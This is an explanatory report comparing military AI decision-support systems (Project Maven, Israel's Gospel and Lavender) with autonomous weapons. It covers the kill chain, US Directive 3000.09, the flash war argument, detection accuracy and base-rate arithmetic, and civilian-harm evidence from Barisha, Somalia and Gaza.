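# Where militaries use AI: intelligence and targeting support compared with autonomous weapons

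## The kill chain, decision support and the flash war argument

Armed forces use artificial intelligence in two broad ways. AI decision-support systems analyse data and suggest targets or actions for a person to accept or reject. Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Public debate has focused mostly on these weapons, nicknamed "killer robots", and has given rise to the fear of a "flash war", in which opposing automated systems interact to start or escalate fighting faster than people can stop it. American, Israeli and Ukrainian forces have also used a good deal of AI for tasks that come well before anyone fires. Soldiers organise these tasks in a standard sequence called the kill chain.

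### The six steps

The kill chain runs from detecting a possible target to striking it and checking the result. Its six steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose a lorry carrying a ballistic missile leaves its shelter and drives along a forest road while a surveillance drone is overhead.

To *find* the launcher, a person or a program has to search hours of footage of empty road and notice a long vehicle that might be one. To *fix* it, analysts work out what the vehicle is and exactly where it is, perhaps by checking the video against a radar image or an intercepted radio signal. The launcher keeps moving, so the drone has to *track* it to keep the coordinates current. In the *target* step, staff check that the rules of engagement allow a strike, look for civilians nearby and choose a weapon that can arrive in time, and a commander approves or refuses the strike. To *engage*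 is to fire, and to *assess* is to look again and see whether the launcher is burning or has driven off. If it has driven off, the chain starts over.

Decision-support software can help at every step except the firing itself. An image-recognition model can flag the vehicle in the footage, and other software can merge the video with the radio signal and keep the position current. At the target step, software can nominate the launcher (put it forward as a candidate for attack, before anyone approves a strike), rank it against other candidates, or propose an aircraft to hit it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military AI systems, describes the same division of labour using the OODA loop, US Air Force colonel John Boyd's model of decision-making as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Decision support mainly serves observation and orientation,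 then offers a ranked set of options for the decision. Engineers built such systems as early as the 1970s, using elaborate hand-written decision trees. Machine learning replaced much of the rule-writing with training on data, which is why the software can now work through video, intercepted calls and social-media posts.

A weapon is autonomous when it, rather than a person, selects the
 particular target it strikes. If a commander picks out a launcher on a screen and a munition homes in on it, a person has chosen the target, even if jamming cuts the radio link and onboard software steers the last part of the flight. This is called terminal guidance. If the commander instead sends a munition to circle over a forest and attack any launcher of a given model that it recognises, the munition is autonomous, because it finds, selects and strikes a vehicle that no person specifically chose. The recognition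 software could be identical in both munitions and in an analyst's workstation.

Wood and colleagues distinguish decision support from weapons because a valid criticism of one type of system often does not apply to another. For example, the concern that analysts trust a ranked list too readily has little bearing on a munition that loses its radio link in the last kilometre.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

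The most widely used official definitions come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 directive. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version had "human operator". As Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, the Pentagon dropped "human" but defined an operator as a person, so the change matters less than it might seem.

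Within this class, the directive defines operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets by themselves but let a person stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may detect and identify possible targets, cue them to the operator, time the shot and steer itself to the target, provided that a person chooses the target. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. So the munition set to attack any launcher of a given model is an autonomous weapon, while the one that homes in on the launcher the commander picked is semi-autonomous.

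Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition leaves open whether the drones may hunt them one by one as remnants of the group that the commander approved.

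The directive allows autonomous weapons, but most need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this requirement for urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this approval, and neither do supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by engaging objects such as incoming missiles. All these weapons, including the exempt ones, must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive sets no fixed measure of what is appropriate.

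The directive's scope matters more than its definitions for a comparison with decision support. It excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous "systems that are not weapon systems", along with unarmed platforms, mines and cyber capabilities. It therefore doesn't cover the drone that films the launcher or a program at headquarters that flags the launcher and recommends a strike, although it never mentions decision support by name. Oddly, the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes cueing and prioritising targets, so the directive covers these functions in a weapon system but not on a separate server. Software on that server is still subject to the law of war and the Pentagon's general principles for AI, but not to the senior review.

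That border may move, because in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised text seems to have come out by early October, so the 2023 wording is still the one to work from. Just Security wants the update to cover AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation, since it is unclear how they fit into the current categories.

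Outside the Pentagon, people more often classify weapons by the human's place in a "loop". *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) gives the version that Human Rights Watch popularised. With a human *in* the loop, a person selects the target and orders the attack. With a human *on* the loop, the machine selects and attacks targets, but a supervisor can override it. With a human *out of* the loop, the machine does this without anyone able to override it. In the forest, a munition with a human in the loop would wait for the operator to confirm the launcher, and one with a human on the loop would attack unless the operator stopped it in time. Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to the operator-supervised one.

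US policy does not require a human in the loop, though American officers often speak as if it did. Discussing the 2012 directive, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the phrase appears nowhere in Pentagon policy. Having a human in the loop also doesn't guarantee careful review. Decision support keeps a person in the loop by definition, whether a commander approves each suggestion after a glance or spends an hour on it.

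### The flash war argument

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the 2012 directive, made the best-known version of the flash war argument, which he models on the stock market. He presented it in 2018 in the Foreign Policy article "A Million Mistakes a Second" and at greater length in his book *Army of None*, which has a part titled "Flash War".

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell to almost 1,000 points, about 9 per cent, below its opening level. Much of the fall came within a few minutes, and the index recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. US regulators traced the crash to one large automated order to sell stock-index futures in an already unsettled market. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another, while other buyers withdrew. Prices steadied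 after an automatic safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Nobody had planned the crash, and it did not require any single program to malfunction.

Scharre applies this argument to war. Speed is an advantage in combat, so each side has a reason to automate its reactions, and a stronger one if it believes the other side is doing so. *Army of None* covers this pressure in a chapter subtitled "An Arms Race in Speed". Once both sides have automated, their systems respond to each other, though neither side has been able to test its software against the enemy's. A few bad exchanges could follow before anyone at headquarters understands the first. Markets have circuit breakers, which pause trading in a stock when its price moves too fast, but these rely on an authority that can halt trading for everyone, and no such authority exists on a battlefield.

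The book also uses a second financial disaster, which AI and Faith retells in a review. In 2012, a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital made 4 million trades in 45 minutes and lost the company $460 million, more than the $365 million in assets it had at the start of the day. Knight's program malfunctioned on its own, whereas a flash crash results from many programs interacting. A weapon that failed as Knight's software did would cause a terrible accident, but it would lead to a flash war only if the other side's machines responded.

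The analogy is also weak in one respect, because trading programs act on each other through prices thousands of times a second without anyone's permission, while weapons have to travel to their targets and most still wait for an order. Scharre grants much of this. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he repeated his warning about a flash war but said the kind of battlefield it would require was several decades off. He noted that most of the drones in Ukraine were remotely controlled and did not cooperate with each other, and that machine control at superhuman speed was confined to a narrow set of uses, chiefly the automatic modes of air and missile defences.

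The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer (2017) raised a similar concern in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, an article in the journal *Survival*. Drawing on Cold War history and experience with remotely controlled drones, they argued that autonomous weapons would spread easily and set off an arms race, and that crisis instability and a higher risk of escalation would follow. A crisis is unstable when each side has reason to strike first because it might lose its own forces by waiting; weapons that react instantly reduce the time either side can safely wait. Altmann and Sauer thought these dangers justified a critical stance towards the whole class of weapon. Scharre considers a general ban unrealistic and would seek narrower limits, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

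Both arguments centre on weapons that fire on their own. So do the most influential warnings of a flash war, but some others do not. Three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), opened an article in the military journal *PRISM* with an imaginary history in which US and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange in the western Pacific, although neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons. More recently, the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania has applied the flash-crash comparison to AI decision systems that interact with one another.

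### King's opposing thesis

Anthony King, a professor of war studies at the University of Exeter, thinks the attention to autonomous weapons is misdirected. His *AI, Automation, and War* (2025) argues that armed forces have used AI over the past decade mainly to process data at a scale and speed beyond human capacity, and will continue to do so. In King's account, AI gives commanders a better view of the battlefield and helps their staffs plan, choose targets and run cyber operations faster, but it does not replace the commanders. He thinks the large change is organisational, since civilian programmers now work inside military headquarters and the forces depend on the companies that employ them. He calls the result a "military-tech complex".

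King's main evidence is interviews with insiders in the United States, Britain and Israel. Jacobin's review of the book, *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation*, counts 123 interviews, while an endorsement by the political scientist Sarah Kreps on the publisher's page gives 126. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*, he also reads the strategy documents of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and NATO, and finds that the Western ones show a steadier interest in mastering data than in autonomous killing. His cases include Project Maven, the US programme that applies AI to sensor data, the Israeli target-suggestion systems Gospel and Lavender, and Delta, Ukraine's digital battlefield map.

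This is good evidence of how the people who build and use these systems spend their time, and secrecy leaves few better ways to find out. But more than 120 interviews cannot show what share of spending goes to decision support or how many autonomous weapons are in the field. Officers and software executives also have an interest in stressing that a human remains in charge. The interviews come from three countries, so for Russia and China the argument relies on documents, which show what a government wants known about its plans. Nimra Javed, who reviewed the book for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, overstates the case in writing that it "utterly disproves" the notion of autonomous fighting, because a force can use AI mainly for intelligence and still field weapons that choose their own targets.

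King's thesis describes how militaries use AI now and forecasts how they will use it. He and Scharre broadly agree about the present, in which people still steer most of the drones on the battlefield. Scharre expects competition to push human operators out over the coming decades, and King does not. A survey of today's systems can test King's description of the present, but it can provide only some evidence for either forecast.

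The first question is whether military AI is concentrated in intelligence, planning and suggesting targets, measured by money, systems in service or the work those systems do. If it is, the second question is whether the risk of escalation is concentrated there too. A yes to the first would not settle the second. An automatic firing mode that a navy switches on twice a year could be more dangerous than software that ten thousand analysts use every day. But a program that mistakes a timber lorry for a missile launcher could also lead a commander, with every human safeguard in place, to order a strike that the other side takes for the start of a war.

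## How Project Maven turns sensor data into possible targets

Project Maven is the American programme that best fits King's description. The Pentagon started it in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Some drones filmed around the clock over Iraq and Afghanistan, and nobody reviewed the footage. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites the chief technology officer of the commercial satellite company Maxar, who told the think tank in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery. The first Maven software only picked out objects and people in the drone video so that analysts knew where to look.

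Google was an early technology partner but withdrew in 2018, after employees protested against its part in military AI. Palantir, a data-integration company, replaced it soon afterwards and has been the main industrial partner since. In 2022 the Pentagon divided the programme. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, took over the computer-vision models, while the Chief Digital and AI Office paid for licences for Palantir's software, the Maven Smart System, and managed its text functions.

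### A permanent program

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Smart System a "program of record", a formally approved acquisition program written into the defence budget. His memo moved oversight of the system to the Chief Digital and AI Office. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, the memo gave officials almost two dozen tasks to finish by the end of September and let the research and engineering office adjust the timetable if a task threatened to interrupt service to the forces.

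Whether the Pentagon met that deadline is unclear, since it does not seem to have announced the end of the transition. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), published eight days before the deadline, still described the transition as ordered but not completed. The software kept spreading. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a licence covering the whole Marine Corps took effect on 1 October, the first day of the new fiscal year. But a service can buy a wider licence before the paperwork for a permanent program is complete.

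The number of users passed 20,000 in May 2025. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, put it at about 50,000 in January 2026 and at more than 100,000 on 22 September, and he linked the increase to the war with Iran.

Maven's 100,000 users do not all choose targets. According to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, some 5,500 Marines used the system in the month before an August training summit, and the Corps now files its routine situation reports through a Maven application. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, counts supply chains, force readiness and budgeting data among the newer uses. The user figures are good evidence that American forces have adopted AI-enabled data software on a large scale, which supports King, but much weaker evidence of how much targeting the software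 does.

### One detection, from feed to strike

People use the name Maven for two things. Maven's detection models are image-recognition programs that mark objects of interest in video and satellite pictures, which the Pentagon calls automated target recognition. The Maven Smart System is the software that displays those marks alongside other information. Several defence contractors helped to train the models, and the Smart System can also take in detections from outside software, as Palantir described in March 2026. A poor model can miss a launcher or mark one that isn't there, and the Smart System's map will display the false detection as clearly as a real one.

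Suppose that the drone watching the missile launcher on the forest road now belongs to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Its video enters the Smart System along with many other feeds, which can include other drone video, satellite imagery, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. The journalist Katrina Manson, in her 2026 book *Project Maven*, counted 179 data sources in Central Command's version in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen considerably since. Many of the sensors had their own data formats, so staff used to consult several unconnected systems and sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in March 2026 that his people had spent 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it.

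A detection model examines the video and draws a yellow box around the lorry on the analyst's screen. At this point the software has found something that resembles the launchers in its training data. The analyst then looks at the image and accepts or corrects the label. In a public demonstration in March 2026, Stanley did this with three clicks, and the object became a detection he could move into a targeting workflow.

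Merging the feeds helps most in the fix and track steps, because the Smart System's map shows radar images and radio signals from the same spot alongside the video. If the radio signal is of a type that only missile units use, the analyst has a reason besides the lorry's appearance to trust the yellow box.

Once staff treat the launcher as a target, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The user can compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. The interface also shows the user where friendly forces and civilian populations are. The user then orders the strike through the system and watches the result on the drone feed, which is the assess step. Stanley said that this sequence used to take eight or nine separate systems. By September he was giving a looser count of "six, eight, ten", as quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s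 everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

Maven is still decision support, even though it is used from the first sighting to the order, because a person accepts the label, picks the weapon and gives the order. Outsiders can't tell how much thought goes into each of those acts. CSIS writes that the Smart System can speed up targeting decisions without losing rigour or judgment, but it offers no measurement of this, such as how often analysts reject a label or how long they spend on one. Nearly everything public about the workflow comes from demonstrations by the Pentagon and Palantir. One former senior defence official, speaking anonymously to DefenseScoop, called Stanley's demonstration an "extended Palantir commercial" that left out part of what the system does. The same official complained that viewers had concluded from it, wrongly in the official's view, that AI was running the war in the Middle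 East.

### What large language models add

The detection models work on images, while large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let the Smart System work on text as well. Terrill reports that, according to defence officials, the system processes about 6 million pages a day. Palantir connects the language models to the Smart System through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. One of its tools answers questions about documents that a user uploads, another provides assistants that can draw on the organisation's own information, and a third lets people who can't program build small functions. Language models also help with the slow process of deciding which intelligence the United States may share with an ally, by searching the relevant policies. Anthropic's model Claude has supplied these functions so far, but a dispute between the company and the Pentagon has put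 its future there in doubt.

Uses closer to targeting are harder to document. Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency until 2025, told Manson that a language model can take in thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. He also said it can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and draw up possible courses of action. In the launcher example, a model might detect that similar lorries have left the same shelter every third night and suggest that the unit is rehearsing a launch. A Palantir demonstration from 2023 showed an analyst asking an AI assistant about the battlefield, receiving several proposed plans and carrying one forward in the same window. The demonstration used an imagined scenario and features still to come, so it shows what the company wanted to build but isn't evidence of what soldiers now do.

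If language models do work this way in practice, they change what the human reviewer has to check. An analyst who doubts a yellow box can zoom in on the lorry, but one who doubts that a unit is rehearsing a launch has to go back through weeks of detections or trust the summary. Going back through the detections takes much longer, and saving that time is the reason for using the model.

### How often the detector is right

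Published figures on Maven's accuracy are few and old. Manson reported for Bloomberg in February 2024 that, in a comparison from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time. Maven's software did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. The first generation of models had done worse. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a news site's summary of a report that cites Manson's book, the book puts those models' detection accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent.

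These numbers are from earlier in the programme. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, and CSIS judges that the Smart System's performance has improved dramatically since 2024, but that judgment covers the whole system and includes no detection rate. No newer public comparison with human analysts seems to exist, so outsiders do not know whether the gap has closed or whether snow still causes problems. In his memo, Feinberg promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" for the new program of record. That testing may produce such figures, but they might not be made public.

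A commander could not tell from a single accuracy figure whether a detector's errors were missed launchers or timber lorries flagged as launchers, and the two errors have different consequences. How many alerts are false also depends on how rare launchers are among the vehicles the detector examines.

A detector that most people would call good can still raise more false alerts than correct ones. Suppose, using invented numbers that do not describe Maven, that the sensors record 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. The detector finds 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other vehicles. It therefore raises 90 correct alerts and 198 false ones (2 per cent of 9,900), so only 31 per cent of its 288 alerts are correct.

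The general rule is that the share of correct alerts equals the correct alerts divided by all alerts, or

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of launchers among all vehicles, *d* the share of launchers that the detector finds, and *f* the share of other vehicles that it wrongly flags. Changing one number at a time shows which of them matters most here:

| Illustrative case (10,000 vehicles) | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
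|---|---|---|---|
| 100 launchers, 90% found, 2% of the rest flagged | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| The detector finds every launcher | 100 | 198 | 34% |
| It wrongly flags 1% of the rest instead of 2% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Only 10 of the vehicles are launchers | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| 1,000 of the vehicles are launchers | 900 | 180 | 83% |

Detecting every launcher barely raises the share of alerts that are correct, because the false alerts come from ordinary vehicles, which are far more numerous. The rarity of launchers affects that share most. With the same software, five in six alerts would be correct for an armoured column travelling with its launchers, but only one in 25 on a quiet road in peacetime. A test on a range full of military vehicles would therefore overstate how well the detector performs in a crisis before fighting starts.

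Such a detector is still useful because it cuts the number of vehicles the analyst has to check from 10,000 to 288, and Project Maven set out to reduce that workload. If the analyst then rejects nine in ten of the false alerts and keeps all the real ones, about 82 per cent of the remaining alerts are correct. Checking against another sensor can raise the figure further, provided the two sensors don't make the same mistakes. A decoy built to look like a launcher, for example, may fool both the radar and the camera. If the analyst accepts every alert, the figure stays at 31 per cent. The software also missed ten launchers among the 9,712 vehicles it didn't flag, and the analyst now has less reason to look there.

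### The Barisha strike

Even a correct detection can lead to a disputed strike. On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, describes what happened on a nearby road. It relies on Manson's book for Maven's part and on interviews by the American broadcaster NPR for the survivor's account.

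Two friends were driving a man named Barakat home from work at an olive press when Maven's software detected their vehicle, which human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, and helicopters hit the vehicle. Both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. Barakat lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results. The public learned of Maven's role only in 2026, from Manson's book.

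On this account, the model correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and a test of the software would have scored the detection as a success. The dispute is about who was in the vehicle and whether they posed a threat, which a vehicle-detection model can't determine. The software helped to find the vehicle, and people were responsible for the later steps in the kill chain.

Outsiders can't determine how much the detection mattered to the commander's decision. He may have had other information about the vehicle, or he may have acted mainly because something was moving near a raid in progress. Without Maven, he might never have known the vehicle was there. In that limited sense the software contributed to the strike, though a person ordered it.

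### Civilian deaths in Somalia

One strike can't show whether Maven has made American targeting more or less dangerous for civilians. The same investigation's study of Somalia, published in November 2026, seems to be the only attempt to look for a pattern in the early years. Maven's software reached Baledogle airbase there in December 2017, according to Manson. Its developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration into military units, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars, and Manson adds that mistakes there carried less operational risk.

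In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, the version of the study that The Intercept published, Shabibi (2026) compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before and the two years after December 2017. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from roughly one in seven before Maven's arrival to more than one in five afterwards.

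The increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, since 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians if each had been as deadly as before. The other 19 reflect a higher toll per strike, which rose from about 0.4 deaths to 0.5. The evidence for that second increase is weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine incidents, and in samples this small, a change from one in seven to a little over one in five could easily be chance.

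Maven was meant to find more targets and find them faster, so a rise in the number of strikes would be expected if it worked as intended. Such software could make each strike more accurate and still lead to more civilian deaths, because there would be more strikes. But American policy changed in the same period, and that could have caused the same rise by itself. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of "active hostilities". Before that, commanders could attack suspected members of the armed group Al Shabaab only if they judged them a threat to the United States and were nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Afterwards they could attack anyone they considered a member, with less coordination between the military and the intelligence agencies, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*.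 The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

The longer record fits the policy explanation well. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 strikes in Somalia during Obama's eight years in office and 219 during Trump's first four. But the looser rules were already in force for about nine months of the "before" period, so they don't line up exactly with the break in December 2017 either. A month-by-month count might help separate the effect of the rules from that of Maven, but it would not show which strikes used Maven, because the Pentagon keeps that secret. The software's arrival at an airbase doesn't prove that anyone relied on it, particularly when the early models performed so poorly on unfamiliar ground.

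The death toll itself is also uncertain. The study's two minimum figures add up to 104 deaths in four years, but Airwars' running tally, *US Forces in Somalia*, gives a range of 91 to 167 for the entire campaign since 2007. The tally includes only deaths from incidents that Airwars rates as fairly well reported or that the US military has confirmed, so the study presumably counted weaker allegations too. That is reasonable if it did so for both periods, but it makes the totals less certain than the word "minimum" suggests. The official figures are no better guide. American forces have confirmed only five civilian deaths over the same campaign. In early 2020 they acknowledged just two, while Airwars estimated 71 to 139, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020).

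Shabibi does not claim to have shown that Maven caused the deaths, and he writes that establishing AI's role from a large enough sample is "nigh impossible" while the Pentagon discloses so little. He concludes more firmly that no evidence supports the common claim by the technology's advocates that it reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somali data support that conclusion only in that they can't show either a benefit or a harm. When Airwars and The Intercept asked Palantir for a response, the company said its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The reply, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, included no supporting strike data.

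## How Israel's systems suggest targets

The Americans have put most of their targeting functions into one product, Maven, while the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reportedly use separate programs. One suggests buildings to attack, another rates people as likely members of an armed group, a third signals when a listed person is at home, and a fourth plans the air strikes. All four count as decision support because none of them fires a weapon. Most public information about Maven comes from its promoters, while the evidence on the Israeli programs comes mostly from anonymous officers who criticise how their army used them, and from the army's denials.

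### What each program does

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests places as targets. The IDF (2024) describes it as a tool that merges data from separate collections and directs analysts to physical objects that are more likely to be linked to an armed group. Suppose an informer mentions a workshop, satellite pictures show lorries unloading there at night, and a known rocket engineer's phone often connects nearby. Three teams may hold those reports without comparing them. If software matches all three to one address, an analyst has a reason to look at the building. According to media accounts summarised by RUSI, a British defence think tank, the output also includes an estimate of how many civilians a strike would kill.

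Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the IDF, gave the best-known figure for its speed. He said the army had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the war of May 2021 "the machine produced 100 targets in one day". *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that he was counting targets nominated, not strikes commanders approved. He was also comparing a yearly total with a single day of war, when more analysts were presumably at work and more intelligence was coming in, so the figures can't show how much of the increase was due to the software.

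*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, draws on accounts from six intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war in Gaza. They described Lavender as a program that marks suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, down to the lowest ranks, as potential targets. The IDF says Lavender is only a database.

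The same officers described Where's Daddy?, which tracks listed people and alerts the military when they enter the family home. In the kill chain, Lavender nominates the person and Where's Daddy? locates him. The officers said the army preferred to strike a man at home, usually at night, because he was easier to find there, although his family was usually there too.

A program that tracks phones can be wrong about where their owners are. In the 2026 documentary *NAZA*, directed by Abraham and Rachel Szor, a soldier described the bombing of a flat whose resident had gone out without his phone. The man's two young daughters were at home, and the soldier said both died, according to *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026). It is unclear whether Where's Daddy? was involved in that strike. A review of the film, WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers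 describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026), describes the technology as using children's words to confirm that their fathers are home. But The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* criticizes the film for not making clear whether Where's Daddy? is software or a procedure.

Fire Factory is used at the planning stage. Sylvia (2025) reports that it was first used in combat during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, where it processed large amounts of data so that staff could plan air strikes quickly. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that it takes targets the military has already approved, calculates the munitions needed, assigns the targets to aircraft and drones, and proposes a timetable. Because the targets are already approved, it can't add the wrong person to a list, but it lets an air force strike the targets on a long list sooner.

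### How a score becomes a list

According to the officers, Lavender is a scoring system. Engineers building such a system start with people they already consider members of an armed group and gather data about them, such as whom they call and which chat groups they have joined. A model learns from these examples which combinations of traits are common among members and rare among other people, then compares everyone else with that pattern. Fortune (2024), summarising Abraham's investigation, reports that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 according to how many of the traits they matched. Someone has to choose a threshold, and everyone who scores above it goes on the list. A score of 80 means a closer match than a score of 70, not an 80 per cent chance of membership.

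Mistakes in the training examples lead to mistakes in the scores. According to Fortune, the training data included some civil defence workers, whose job is to rescue people from bombed buildings. A model trained on this data would tend to give other rescue workers high scores. Testers who used the same labels would count those scores as correct, so the measured error rate would be too low.

Outsiders do not know Lavender's exact inputs. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that the Israeli tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. According to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day*, the organisation found methods in Israeli military publications that link a person to an armed group through social contacts, shared chat groups or repeated changes of phone and address. These traits can become less reliable signs of membership once a war starts. In peacetime, a man who changes his phone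 and address every few weeks may well be hiding. After October 2023, a large part of Gaza's population moved repeatedly, and people might borrow a phone only because they had lost their own in the rubble. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

The threshold determines how many members the list misses and how many other people it wrongly includes. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this and do not describe Lavender. Suppose a model scores 100,000 people, of whom 3,000 belong to an armed group:

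| Illustrative threshold | Members listed | Members missed | Non-members listed | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 50 | 3% |
| 80 | 2,250 | 750 | 250 | 10% |
| 70 | 2,700 | 300 | 1,300 | 33% |
| 60 | 2,900 | 100 | 5,800 | 67% |

At a threshold of 80, the list has 2,500 names, and one in ten belongs to a non-member. Lowering the threshold to 70 adds 1,500 names, of which 1,050, or seven in ten, belong to non-members. About a third of the longer list is then wrong. A commander who has worked through one list and asks for more names therefore gets names that are much more likely to be wrong, even though the software hasn't changed. An error rate measured at one threshold is also a poor guide to the error rate at another.

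The right threshold depends on what happens to the people on the list. A threshold of 60 might be sensible if an analyst only opens a file on each person, since the analyst would miss few members and could rule out the non-members. If being on the list were enough for a strike, two of every three people attacked at the same threshold would not be members.

### The dispute over the 20-second check

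Abraham's sources said Lavender listed as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. They said the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the list, even though it knew about one identification in ten was wrong. According to the sources, officers did not have to examine the intelligence behind each name. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure it belonged to a man.

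None of these figures is audited. The one-in-ten rate comes from the officers' description of an internal assessment, and Fortune could not verify their accounts. An interviewee in *NAZA* gave an error rate of 15 per cent and said Lavender attributed between 60,000 and 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members. That count is larger than the earlier figure but doesn't necessarily contradict it, since a person can have more than one phone. The Times of Israel objects that the film offers no independent verification for much of its testimony and reveals little about the speakers' roles.

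If the officers are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were listed in error, and the 20-second check did little to find them. Checking that a target is male can catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man who has never belonged to Hamas. Human review would have been a formality, and the officer who described the check called themselves "a stamp of approval".

The IDF rejects this account. Its June 2024 statement, last updated in October 2026, says that Lavender organises and cross-references existing intelligence and that being in it is not enough to make someone a target. Analysts must examine every suggestion from the Gospel independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. An earlier IDF reply to the Guardian went further and denied that the army used any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That denial is hard to reconcile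 with a score from 1 to 100, so the two sides disagree about what Lavender is as well as how officers used it.

The IDF says analysts use the list only to decide where to look. If so, even a list with many errors could be harmless, but that would depend largely on how independently analysts examine each suggestion. According to the IDF, they review a Gospel suggestion using the sources behind it and add other sources where relevant. If the original report put a rocket workshop at the wrong address, an analyst who only rereads that report will repeat the mistake, but one who consults a new source might catch it.

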